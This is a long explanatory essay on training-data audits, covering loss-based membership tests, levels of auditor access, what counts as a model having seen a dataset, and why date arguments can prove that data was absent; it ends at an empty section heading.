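# Proving that a model never saw a dataset, and proving that it did: the asymmetry in training-data audits

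## How a language model takes in data, and what counts as having seen it

A training-data audit is an attempt to establish whether particular data was used to train an AI model. The data might be a novel, a newspaper's archive, a set of medical records or the questions of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. An audit may aim to prove either that the developer used the data or that the developer did not, depending on who needs the proof. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that publishers who sue over unauthorized use must prove that their work was used, while developers must prove that it was not. Companies that adopt an outside model also want proof that data was not used, as do organizations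 that shared sensitive data under an agreement forbidding its use in training.

Some argue that it is easier to prove that a model never saw a dataset than to prove that it did. That depends a good deal on what counts as using a dataset and on how much of the developer's work the auditor can inspect.

### From text to weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are determined by the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Training software feeds the model text, measures the probability it gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments produce a model that can write. The training corpus is all the data used to adjust the weights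 in this way, across every stage of training.

A language model takes in data in several stages, and K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives one of the fullest public accounts of them. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model most of its knowledge. Mid-training, on more carefully chosen material, added about 1.9 trillion tokens. For post-training, the team made five specialist copies of the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training favors the attempts that score well. The team then merged the copies' weights into one model and finished with about 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, which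 is further training on demonstrations of good answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a similar sequence on a smaller scale, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents.

An auditor has to consider every stage of training, because a dataset missing from pretraining can still enter through a fine-tuning set assembled in the last weeks. A model made by merging several specialist models inherits the data of all of them. A fine-tuned model likewise inherits the data of the model it was built on, although disclosure rules can hide this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must publish about their data to offer a general-purpose model in the EU,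 and the summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. But a company that modifies an existing model need only describe the data it added, so a reader has to trace the model back to the original to learn what other data went into it.

The sources are just as varied. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists pages gathered by the company's own web crawler, public collections such as Common Crawl, commercially licensed datasets, other private datasets, physical texts the company acquired, chats from users who allowed this use or sent feedback, and text written by other AI models. A training cutoff is the date after which no new data entered the corpus. These collections have different end dates, so one model can have several cutoffs.

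Language models now train on large amounts of text written by other models. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic. In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may train on the teacher's written answers, or it may train to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. Shetty and colleagues use the second variant in their method. In both cases, the student's corpus contains what the teacher produced but may contain none of the texts the teacher learned from.

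Training does not leave a readable copy of each text in the model. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes, while the released training data takes up 21.6 terabytes, about 1,200 times as much, so the weights could not hold all of it word for word. Most passages only slightly raise the probability the model gives to their wording, and this effect is mixed with those of similar passages. Passages that recur many times can have a much larger effect. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that removing duplicates from C4, a large collection of web text, cut memorization about tenfold. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training sequence as memorized when the model gives it unusually high probability, and reserves "extraction" for the narrower case where prompting gets the model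 to reproduce it. Much training text is not memorized by this definition, and not all memorized text can be extracted.

### Loss, and how a test can be wrong

The usual measure of the trace is loss. For a single token, loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. For example, after "It is a truth universally", a model might assign "acknowledged" a probability of 0.95 and "accepted" a probability of 0.01. The loss would be about 0.05 if the next word in the text is "acknowledged" and about 4.6 if it is "accepted". The loss of a whole text is the average over its tokens, measured in nats per token, and a lower loss means the text was easier for the model to predict.

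In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, on twelve famous lines from literature and history, each of which typically appears about a thousand times in the model's published corpus. The median loss was 1.90 nats per token for these lines, 2.69 for nearly identical lines with a word changed, and 3.57 for ordinary sentences written for the study. This means the model gave a typical token in the three groups a probability of about 15, 7 and 3 percent. Loss reflects exposure, but also how well the words fit together and the style of the text. A swapped word tends to fit its sentence less well than the author's own, and plain modern sentences differ in style from Austen and the King James Bible. Guessing from such figures whether a given text was in the corpus is called membership inference, and a text that was in the corpus is called a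 member.

Because many things affect loss, auditors use hypothesis tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester rejects only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. In most audits, the null hypothesis is that the text was absent from the training data. For example, an auditor might try a loss test on 100 members and 100 comparable non-members, flagging any text below a certain loss as "trained on". If the test flags 5 of the non-members and 20 of the members, its false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) is 5 percent, and its power (the share of members it catches) is 20 percent.

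Of the 25 flagged texts, 20 are members, so a flag is fairly good evidence here. Of the 175 unflagged texts, 95 are non-members, or 54 percent, compared with 50 percent before the test, so an auditor learns almost nothing from a negative result when the test is weak. The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on the proportion of members among the texts tested. If only 1 text in 100 were a member, the same rule applied to 10,000 texts would produce 20 correct flags and 495 false ones.

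This is why an auditor cannot argue that a dataset was absent from training just because a test for its presence found nothing. Shetty and colleagues criticize earlier methods because they can only detect, or fail to detect, that a developer used a dataset. To get positive evidence of absence, an auditor has to start by assuming that the model was trained on the data, then try to reject that assumption with a measurement that would come out differently if the data had been missing.

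The number of control texts can also limit how strict a test is. One way to set the threshold, which Cooper and colleagues formalize, is to score a group of control texts that were certainly absent from the training data and rank the suspect text among them. With N controls, the lowest false positive rate that such a test can certify is 1/(N + 1). With 99 controls, for example, the lowest rate is 1 percent, however extreme the suspect text's score.

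Choosing a threshold is partly arbitrary, so researchers often report AUC, which summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. AUC is the chance that a randomly picked member scores as more member-like than a randomly picked non-member. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.0. Nik Khah's loss test scored 0.60 on sentences from the middle of novels and 0.83 on the famous lines, each compared with altered or absent sentences of the same kind. AUC is a poor guide where a false accusation would do serious harm, because a test can have a respectable AUC and still make too many errors at strict thresholds.

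### Who can inspect what

Each of these tests requires some access to the model, and four levels of access matter for training-data questions. At the lowest level, the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. The second level adds token probabilities, which let the auditor compute the loss of any chosen text. The third level adds the weights, which let the auditor examine the model's internals and train it further. The highest level is access to the training record, meaning the developer's logs, data lists, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

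| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Prompting the model and comparing its replies with a text | Rights holders, most customers, regulators; benchmark makers testing a closed model |
| Token probabilities | Measuring loss on a chosen text | Customers of services that still return them; anyone who has the weights |
| Weights | Measuring loss, examining internals, further training | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone |
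| Training record | Searching the corpus itself and tracing what entered when | The developer; for a few fully open models, anyone |

The auditing literature names these levels inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) separates white-box access, which covers the weights, from "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents and training data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box also covers the training data, and grey-box means the prompts, logs and document stores of a company that deploys someone else's model. For Shetty and colleagues, grey-box means token probabilities. The difference matters in practice because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, an auditor with white-box access typically gets the weights and source code without the training data. Such an auditor can measure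 the trace of a text very precisely but cannot search the corpus for it.

Token probabilities used to be a realistic middle level of access for outsiders, but they are becoming rarer. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts lists them as unsupported. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. On Google's forum, the user who opened *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them. Many published membership tests need these probabilities, but with many closed frontier models an outsider can only read the replies.

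Public documents reveal little about what a model was trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages and spends about half a page on training data and process. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU summaries should give rights holders a list of the top 10 percent of domains that a large developer scraped. In the corresponding box for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instead describes kinds of website and mentions top-level domains such as .com and .org. By December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), listed 80 summaries it had found and 46 models that appeared to need one but lacked it. Even a regulator has little more information, since the European Commission states that its AI Office will not check whether particular works went into training.

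The *K2-Horizon* release includes 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and the pretraining data, which shows how large a full record is. For mid-training and post-training, it provides the programs that produce the data so that others can regenerate it. These programs are as good as the data for most research, but they may not be enough for an audit. An audit has to establish which words the model was trained on, and a language model asked to write the same exercise twice will often word it differently.

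### Defining "saw the dataset"

Even with the record in hand, checking for a dataset requires deciding what counts as a match. For example, a confidential engineering report might contain the sentence "The bridge failed at 4:10 a.m. because two bolts had sheared." The training corpus might contain that exact sentence, a near-duplicate with "4.10 am" and a comma before "because", or a paraphrase or summary such as "Sheared bolts brought the bridge down shortly after four." It might also contain none of these, but the developer might have distilled from another model whose corpus did include the report.

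Exact matching is the easiest rule to state, but it is unreliable. Nik Khah counted copies with a public index that finds exact strings of tokens. He treats every count as a minimum because a curly quotation mark or a different line break turns a reprinted sentence into a different string. A search for a 140-word paragraph from a novel typically returned zero matches even though the corpus held many copies of the novel. A developer could run that search and truthfully report no exact match.

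Cooper and colleagues deal with this by defining membership relative to a chosen resolution: a passage length, a measure of the difference between two passages, and a tolerance ε. A passage s is a member if the corpus contains a passage of that length whose difference from s is at most ε. With ε = 0, only exact copies count, while a small positive ε also includes near-duplicates. A non-member is a passage that differs by more than ε from every passage of that length in the corpus. This is stricter than requiring only that the developer set aside the original file.

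Other rules look for shared fragments. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, report that OpenAI checked GPT-4's data for benchmark questions by looking for shared strings of 50 characters, and that Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. To test how well such rules capture what a model can do, they trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token training sequences whose second half the model could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed about 40 percent of the sequences. When they also deleted looser matches, the models completed about 1 percent. Many of the sequences the models could still complete had near-duplicates or shorter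 fragments left in the data, and others were simply predictable, such as counting. They doubt that any single fragment length works as a definition, and their evidence supports this, since a long one misses altered copies and a short one counts any text containing a stock phrase as a member.

Here, inclusion means that the dataset, or a stated part of it, was in the training corpus as exact copies or near-duplicates. Exclusion means that none of it was. A copy counts whatever its source, so if a teacher model reproduces a page of the engineering report and that output ends up in a student model's corpus, the page is included. Paraphrases and summaries are treated separately, because a paraphrase can carry all the facts of a text and none of its wording. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) also treats them separately. In one set of experiments,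 it used a Gemini model to rewrite the texts, fine-tuned on the rewritten versions, and tested for the originals. Indirect exposure means that the corpus contained outputs of another model whose own corpus included the dataset, whether or not those outputs resemble it.

It matters which part of a dataset a claim of inclusion covers, because a single record, a substantial part and the whole need different evidence. One match proves that one record went in. Developers often ingest a source in bulk, as Shetty and colleagues observe, so one match makes it more likely that other records went in too, but does not prove it. Claims about the whole are seldom literally true, since developers remove duplicates and filter for quality after downloading. *Olmo 3* released both a pool of 9 trillion cleaned source tokens for pretraining and the smaller mix actually used. A document can therefore be downloaded,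 cleaned and stored in the pool without being used in training. A claim of exclusion always covers every record, so it is false if even one was used.

The remaining distinction is between training and run time. When a user attaches a file to a chat, or a search tool or connected drive retrieves one, its text goes into the prompt. The model can then quote and summarize the text, but its weights don't change. The European Commission makes the same distinction, leaving run-time input out of the mandatory summary unless the model "actively learns from this input data". Someone who sees only the model's replies can easily confuse text from the prompt with text from training. A company that deploys a model has the logs and document stores that show what was in the prompt, but a rights holder questioning a public chatbot does not.

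### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer never obtained a novel that bloggers, reviewers and students quote all over the web. The famous lines are members of the training corpus, perhaps a thousand times over, and nearly every other sentence is a non-member. It is then true both that the corpus contains parts of the novel and that it contains no copy of the book, so a rights holder and a developer could each pick the statement that suits them without lying. In Nik Khah's data, a mid-book sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one corpus and ten in another, against a median of about 1,200 for the famous lines in the first. Completing the opening line of a classic is therefore weak evidence that a model saw the book. A test should use obscure passages, such as a paragraph from chapter 30, because completing one would be much stronger evidence.

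Suppose a benchmark's questions circulate online without the answers. If a record is a question together with its answer, no complete record was in the corpus, but if the question alone counts, all of them might have been. A rule based on 50 shared characters would flag every item because of its question. The missing answers matter a great deal to a benchmark maker worried about inflated scores, but they are not a full defense, because a developer can have a strong model write solutions to the published questions and train on those. The accurate description is that the questions were included and the official answers were not, so a benchmark maker has to say in advance which fields of a record a claim is about.

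When a user opens the private file in a chat, nothing enters the model's weights, so the file is excluded from the corpus. But the transcript can be kept and used to train a later model. Anthropic states that it may train on chats and coding sessions when users allow it or send feedback, and a file pasted into such a chat would be part of that data. Files can also enter training through records of AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes training on these records, in which the tool responses can include entire file dumps, and notes that some developers now train their models to predict those responses. Others leave the responses out of the loss, so that the model practices only the agent's own actions. Even then, the file is in the training sequence and affects what the model learns to do next, so it belongs in the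 corpus as defined here. Whether the private file is excluded therefore has to be checked for each model version.

### What a wider definition does to exclusion

Widening the definition of "saw" can turn non-members into members but not the reverse, because any text within a small tolerance of a passage is also within a larger one. A dataset excluded under the wide definition is therefore also excluded under the narrow one. A wider definition makes inclusion easier to prove but supports a weaker conclusion, and it makes exclusion harder to prove because there are more places to search.

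Proving that a dataset is absent gets much harder as the definition of a copy broadens. Ruling out exact copies takes a string search over the complete corpus, which a good index can do in milliseconds per query. For near-duplicates, an auditor must choose how much difference to allow and justify that the tolerance is wide enough. Ruling out paraphrases requires comparing meanings across trillions of tokens, with no agreed point at which two passages mean the same thing. Paraphrases are not unusual in training data, and the K2 Team lists rewrites among the contents of two of its five pretraining datasets. A search for a document's original wording would find nothing if the corpus contained only a rewritten version.

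To rule out indirect exposure, an auditor needs the training records of every model that contributed synthetic text, and of every model that contributed to those. Anthropic reports that speech-to-text, language and vision-language models produced synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 and does not name them. A developer with complete records can check whether a copy or near-copy of a file entered its model at any stage. But if some of the synthetic text came from another company's model, checking whether anything from the file reached the developer's model by any route requires records that the developer may never have held.

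## The argument that absence is easier to prove than presence

On logic alone, presence should be easier to prove. Call the dataset D and the training corpus C. "The model saw some of D" means that at least one record in D is also in C:

∃x ∈ D such that x ∈ C

This is an existential claim, and one example proves it. "The model saw none of D" means that every record in D is missing from C:

∀x ∈ D, x ∉ C

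The claim that a model never saw a dataset D has to hold for every part of D. If D is a 400-page engineering report, an auditor can prove inclusion by finding one page in the corpus, but has to search for all 400 pages to prove absence.

People often explain the difficulty by saying that you can't prove a negative. The philosopher Steven Hales (2007), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, points out that any claim can be put in negative form, since proving P also proves that P is not false. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers instead attributes the difference to universal claims, since someone defending one has to justify much more than an opponent, who needs only one counterexample. UT Austin's logic text *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?* contrasts two negative claims. A single baby emu proves that not all birds can fly, but proving by observation that there is no life beyond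 Earth would take a flawless search of the universe.

Training-data claims work the same way. "The model did not see all of D" is a negative claim, and one missing document is enough to prove it. A developer accused of training on a newspaper's whole archive could therefore refute the charge by showing that one article was absent, but that would prove almost nothing about the other articles.

In practice, an existential claim is easy to prove only for someone who can produce the example. A rights holder usually cannot search the corpus, and the weights contain no readable copy of most texts. But a universal claim doesn't always require a search. UT Austin notes that reasoning from a sufficiently exact model of the universe could rule out life beyond Earth without a search. Nobody has such a model, but a single fact can sometimes cover every record in a training corpus. If an engineer wrote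 a report in March 2026 and the developer finished training in 2025, the report was not in the corpus, and nobody has to search for it.

### Four premises

The argument that absence is easier to prove has four premises:

1. Some facts make inclusion impossible. Above all, a developer cannot train on data that did not exist, or that the developer could not obtain, before the weights were final.
2. An auditor can check such facts without examining the model.
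3. No comparable outside fact makes inclusion certain. Data has to be available before the training cutoff to be included, but developers leave out plenty of available data.
4. A model's outputs usually fit both histories, the one in which the developer used the data and the one in which the developer did not.

If all four hold, an outsider can sometimes prove exclusion outright, but can usually show only that inclusion is more or less probable. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make both points in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, although their subject is proof of inclusion. They argue that membership inference on ordinary text cannot prove inclusion, because outsiders cannot bound the false positive rate. They also call data produced after a model's cutoff "necessarily a non-member", provided that the developer has not updated the model since.

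Hales's example of a provable negative helps explain why dates are so much stronger than tests. If unicorns had existed, the fossil record would contain evidence of them. It contains none, so unicorns never existed. Logicians call this pattern modus tollens, and an auditor can use it with a test or with a date:

- If the developer had trained on the report, a loss test would flag it. The test does not flag it, so the developer did not train on it.
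- If the developer had trained on the report, the report would have existed before training ended. It did not exist then, so the developer did not train on it.

Both arguments are valid, but their first premises are not equally reliable. A weak test misses most of the data a model trained on, so the premise about the test is usually false. The premise about dates is true because a text cannot affect training before someone has written it.

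### How much data the dates cover

The strongest ground for concluding that a model never learned from a document, even indirectly, is that the document did not exist when training ended. Nobody could have paraphrased it by then, and no teacher model could have learned from it. Ruling out paraphrases or a teacher model's outputs by searching might require records that the developer never held. A weaker ground is that the developer could not have obtained the data. Zhang and colleagues accept such data as safely outside the training set, but a private file can leak, or an employee can paste it into a chatbot, without the owner finding out.

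Most disputed data is too old for this kind of proof. A novel from 1997 predates every large language model, so its date cannot rule it out of any model's training data. The same is true of most of a newspaper's archive. Dates mainly help people with new data, such as a benchmark maker who has just written questions, or a company that wants to know whether last month's files could be in the model it uses today.

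Only one of the two claims can be true of a given dataset and model, so a fair comparison is between how hard absence is to prove when the data is absent and how hard presence is to prove when it is present. If the 1997 novel is absent, an outsider can't use dates to rule it out, and a test that fails to detect it shows very little. If it is present and the web is full of copies, the outsider may be able to get the model to output whole pages of it. Presence is therefore easier to prove than absence for such a novel, while absence is easier to prove for data newer than the model, but only because the dates rule out inclusion.

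### Whether an outsider can check the dates

A date argument depends on knowing when the data first existed and when the weights stopped changing. Publication records often show when the data appeared, but the end of training is harder to date. Jozefiak (2026), in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, lists 20 current models and finds a cutoff published by the developer for only 10.

An auditor can sometimes use a model's release date when its training cutoff is missing or doubtful. According to Jozefiak, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a training cutoff of January 2025. The version released that month cannot have trained on a text first written in March 2026, whatever its stated cutoff. Ruling out a text from the summer of 2025, however, requires trusting that cutoff. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer might update a model periodically without changing its official cutoff,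 and note that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after the cutoff it states.

An auditor can check the dates without examining the model, but often has to trust the developer that the weights have not changed. This is less of a problem with open weights, because anyone who downloaded them on a known day can show that they have not changed since. With a hosted model, customers see only a name, and the developer can change the weights without changing the name.

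### Why availability does not prove inclusion

A document that didn't exist when a model was trained can't have been in its training data, but no similar outside fact proves that a document was included. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which has a reported cutoff of April 2023. OpenAI might have collected articles from the *New York Times* website in 2022, so an article from February 2023 could be absent even though it predates the cutoff. Developers also discard much of what they collect, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it chose the final mix for Olmo 3.

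Still, texts copied as often as the famous lines in Nik Khah's study are a partial exception. A developer training on a large sample of the English-language web would have to work hard to keep out the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. An auditor can reasonably be more confident that a model saw that sentence than that a date argument based on an unverified cutoff is sound. But this confidence assumes that the developer did what developers usually do, and it applies much more to famous sentences than to the books they come from.

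A developer's admission, or a published training corpus containing the text, would also establish inclusion. Both draw on the training record, where inclusion is again easier to prove than exclusion because it takes only one match rather than a complete search.

### When outputs fit both histories

Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how a model's outputs can mislead an auditor. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer removes every excerpt of the books from a training corpus, and an auditor compares the model's loss on the real text with its loss on a version that uses the other name. Even though the model never trained on the books, its loss would very likely be lower on the real text, because its corpus still contains encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about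 Harry Potter. Zhang and colleagues also doubt the evidence of writers who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT summarized their books, since a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

The same problem arises with scientific discoveries. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's model, and that Claude's new finding matched the team's work. This could happen if the team's chats had reached the training corpus, or if two groups studying the same natural system had found the same thing.

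OpenAI faced a similar question after announcing that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem. According to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether extensive work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, the company's coding agent, could have contributed. OpenAI answered that its investigation had ruled out a contribution from their recent Codex activity. The company can investigate its own systems and deny that the work contributed in a particular way, but an outsider can neither trace how it might have contributed nor check the denial. Because OpenAI's answer covers only recent activity, it leaves open whether any of the pair's earlier work reached its models.

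Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence from a model's outputs as proof of training under mild assumptions: a preference for a random canary over equally likely alternatives, traces of a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording), and long, distinctive passages reproduced word for word. The first two require the owner to prepare the data before releasing it, and the third requires the model to have memorized the text. When the evidence comes from outputs, presence is therefore easier to prove than absence, because a model that fails to reproduce a text may have trained on it without memorizing it.

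### What a test result and a date are each worth

Suppose an auditor begins with even odds that a model trained on a dataset. A weak test flags 10 percent of models that trained on it and 5 percent of models that did not. In 1,000 such audits, 500 of the models would have trained on the data and 500 would not. The test would flag 50 of the first group and 25 of the second, so 50 of the 75 flags would be correct. It would fail to flag 450 and 475. Bayes' theorem gives the same results:

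P(included | flag) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

P(included | no flag) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

A flag raises the auditor's probability of inclusion from 50 to 67 percent, while a miss barely changes it. If the auditor could repeat the test with independent errors, seven flags in a row would raise the probability above 99 percent, but it would take about 85 misses in a row to bring it below 1 percent. Real tests of one model on one dataset tend to make the same errors, so repeating them helps much less. For a single miss to lower the probability to about 1 percent, the test would have to flag 99 percent of models trained on the data, with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate.

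Now suppose that the auditor has a date argument instead, with a 2 percent chance that one of its premises is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide the right formula. They were writing about catastrophes that experts consider nearly impossible, and they observe that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability also has to count the cases in which the argument is flawed:

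P(included) = P(included | sound) × P(sound) + P(included | flawed) × P(flawed)

A sound date argument makes inclusion impossible, so the first term is zero. If a flawed argument returns the auditor to even odds, the second is 0.5 × 0.02, and the probability of inclusion is 1 percent. That is far better than the 49 percent left by the weak test, but it all comes from the premises. With less reliable premises, the same valid argument is worth much less:

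| Chance that a premise is false | Inclusion, if even odds when it is false | Inclusion, if 90% likely when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% |

The last column matters because a false premise can itself be evidence that the dataset was included. If the date was wrong because an earlier version of the dataset had been on the web for years, the developer may well have collected it. Small doubts also add up, so an argument with four premises, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being false, has a nearly 8 percent chance of containing a false one.

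Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its background theory, its model of the particular case, or its calculations. In a date argument, the theory is that a text cannot affect training before it exists, and the calculation is a comparison of two dates. Nearly all the risk is in the model of the case, the assumption that the dates belong to this dataset and this version of the weights. Ord and colleagues leave deliberate fraud out of their analysis, but an auditor has to consider it when the cutoff comes from a developer who would benefit from an earlier one.

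A second argument for absence reduces the risk of error if it can fail only for reasons unrelated to the first. If two independent arguments each have a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.04 percent. If two arguments rely on the same stated training cutoff, the second adds no protection when that cutoff is wrong.

Strong evidence from outputs can also overturn a date argument. Suppose a model outputs three pages of the report word for word. Suppose also that 1 in 100 models trained on the report would do this, but only 1 in a million models not trained on it. An auditor who had put the probability of inclusion at 1 percent should now put it at about 99 percent and start looking for the mistaken date.

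### No sign of presence, evidence of absence and proof of absence

A statement such as "we found no sign that the model trained on this data" can be mistaken for a claim that the model did not train on it. The statement only reports the result of a test, and the test may have had little chance of finding anything. Shetty and colleagues continued training a small model on eight datasets mixed with other text, then applied an existing test for inclusion, LLM Dataset Inference, to five of the eight. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the test detected only two of the five. For a set of medical abstracts, the p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the model had not trained on the data) was 0.78 for the model that had trained on them and 0.60 for the original version, which had not. Treating a higher p-value as stronger evidence that a model had not trained on the abstracts would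 therefore have favored the wrong model.

A result is evidence of absence if it is more likely when the data was absent than when it was present. A miss on any test that works better than chance is therefore some evidence of absence. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, explains that the probability before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so if a flag would raise the probability that the model saw the data, a miss must lower it. How far it falls depends on how reliably training on the data produces a flag. A miss on the weak test above moves the auditor only from 50 to 49 percent, which is hardly different in practice from no evidence.

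*The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* draws on Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic coverage to define when silence is informative. It defines a source as having coverage of an area when, for a high proportion of claims in that area, relying on the source gives a person evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. A good index of a complete corpus has this property for exact copies, so an empty search result is strong evidence that the corpus contains none. The same index has poor coverage of paraphrases, and a weak loss test has poor coverage of almost everything.

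Proving absence requires an argument that rules out inclusion and good reason to accept its premises. Hales notes that nobody can prove every premise, because each proof would need further premises, and that philosophers still debate which ones a person may take "on credit". In an audit, deciding which premises to accept is a practical matter. A company choosing a model might accept the developer's word for the training cutoff and regard the argument as proof, while a court hearing a claim against that developer might reject the same argument without logs.

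Evidence that a model never saw a dataset can also depend on proof that a different model never saw it. Shetty and colleagues designed a test for positive signs of exclusion that compares the audited model with a reference model that never trained on the dataset. They suggest choosing a reference model whose training cutoff predates the dataset's release. If the cutoff date is wrong, the comparison is unreliable, even when the information about the audited model is correct.

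## Showing absence from dates

A date argument for the absence of a dataset has four steps:

1. The data first existed, or first left its owner's hands, on a known date.
2. By then, the developer had finished everything that shaped the model's weights.
3. Nobody has changed the weights since.
4. No earlier draft or copy of the data was in circulation.

If all four are true, the model trained on none of the data. In symbols, let e(x) be the earliest date on which any copy or draft of record x was outside its owner's control, and let w be the date the weights last changed. If e(x) > w for every x in dataset D, then no record of D is in the training corpus.

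An argument from dates has to use the date of the dataset's oldest record. A hospital that releases ten years of patient notes in 2026 can't rely on the release date if it shared some of them with a research partner in 2021. A near-duplicate in the training corpus also counts as inclusion, even if someone else wrote it. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on mathematics contests within days of each contest, when the problems should have been new to every model, and then searched the web for similar problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a contest for American high-school students, 8 were already online in similar form, as was 1 of the 30 in another contest, HMMT 2025. The matches were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results, but someone claiming that a model had never seen the AIME problems would have to deal with those eight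 separately.

### Evidence that the weights were final

The best evidence is a copy of the weights that outsiders held before the data existed. Anyone with the file can compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if a single bit of the file changes. If someone published the hash on a known date, a file that matches it today is the same file. A developer can also commit to secret weights by publishing their hash, but showing that an online service runs those weights takes further proof.

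Dated internal records, such as logs and checkpoints, can cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning in the last week. But the developer writes these records and controls the clocks that timestamp them, and outsiders seldom see the records.

A cutoff declared in a model's documentation is weaker evidence of absence. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that later data stayed out. The date may cover only pretraining, while the developer keeps collecting people's preferences between answers for later training stages. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, likewise treats declared cutoffs as a working assumption rather than a guarantee.

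The weakest evidence comes from the model itself. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, choosing events that nobody could have predicted. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find dates at which a model's scores dropped suddenly. They also collected the cutoffs that developers declared and the cutoffs that models gave when asked:

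| Model | Released | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Apr 2025 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2023, Mar 2024 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 |

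A model's own answer about its cutoff can be wrong by years. The drops are more informative, but Pęzik and colleagues designed their test to find the earliest probable cutoff, and showing absence from dates requires the latest date on which data could have entered. An auditor who took September 2023 as the cutoff for gpt-oss-120b would declare an article from May 2024 absent, even though OpenAI says the training data ran past that month.

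Grok 3's scores held up until mid-December 2024, although xAI declared a November cutoff. The test has only about seven questions a week, too few to date a drop precisely enough to show that xAI's date is wrong. Still, a date argument can fail if the declared cutoff is slightly too early.

Several models' scores drop twice. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer material. That may be right, but in their results, more than a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same month, so part of the drop may come from the questions, or from how well the web covers events from that period.

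### An open-weight model and an online model

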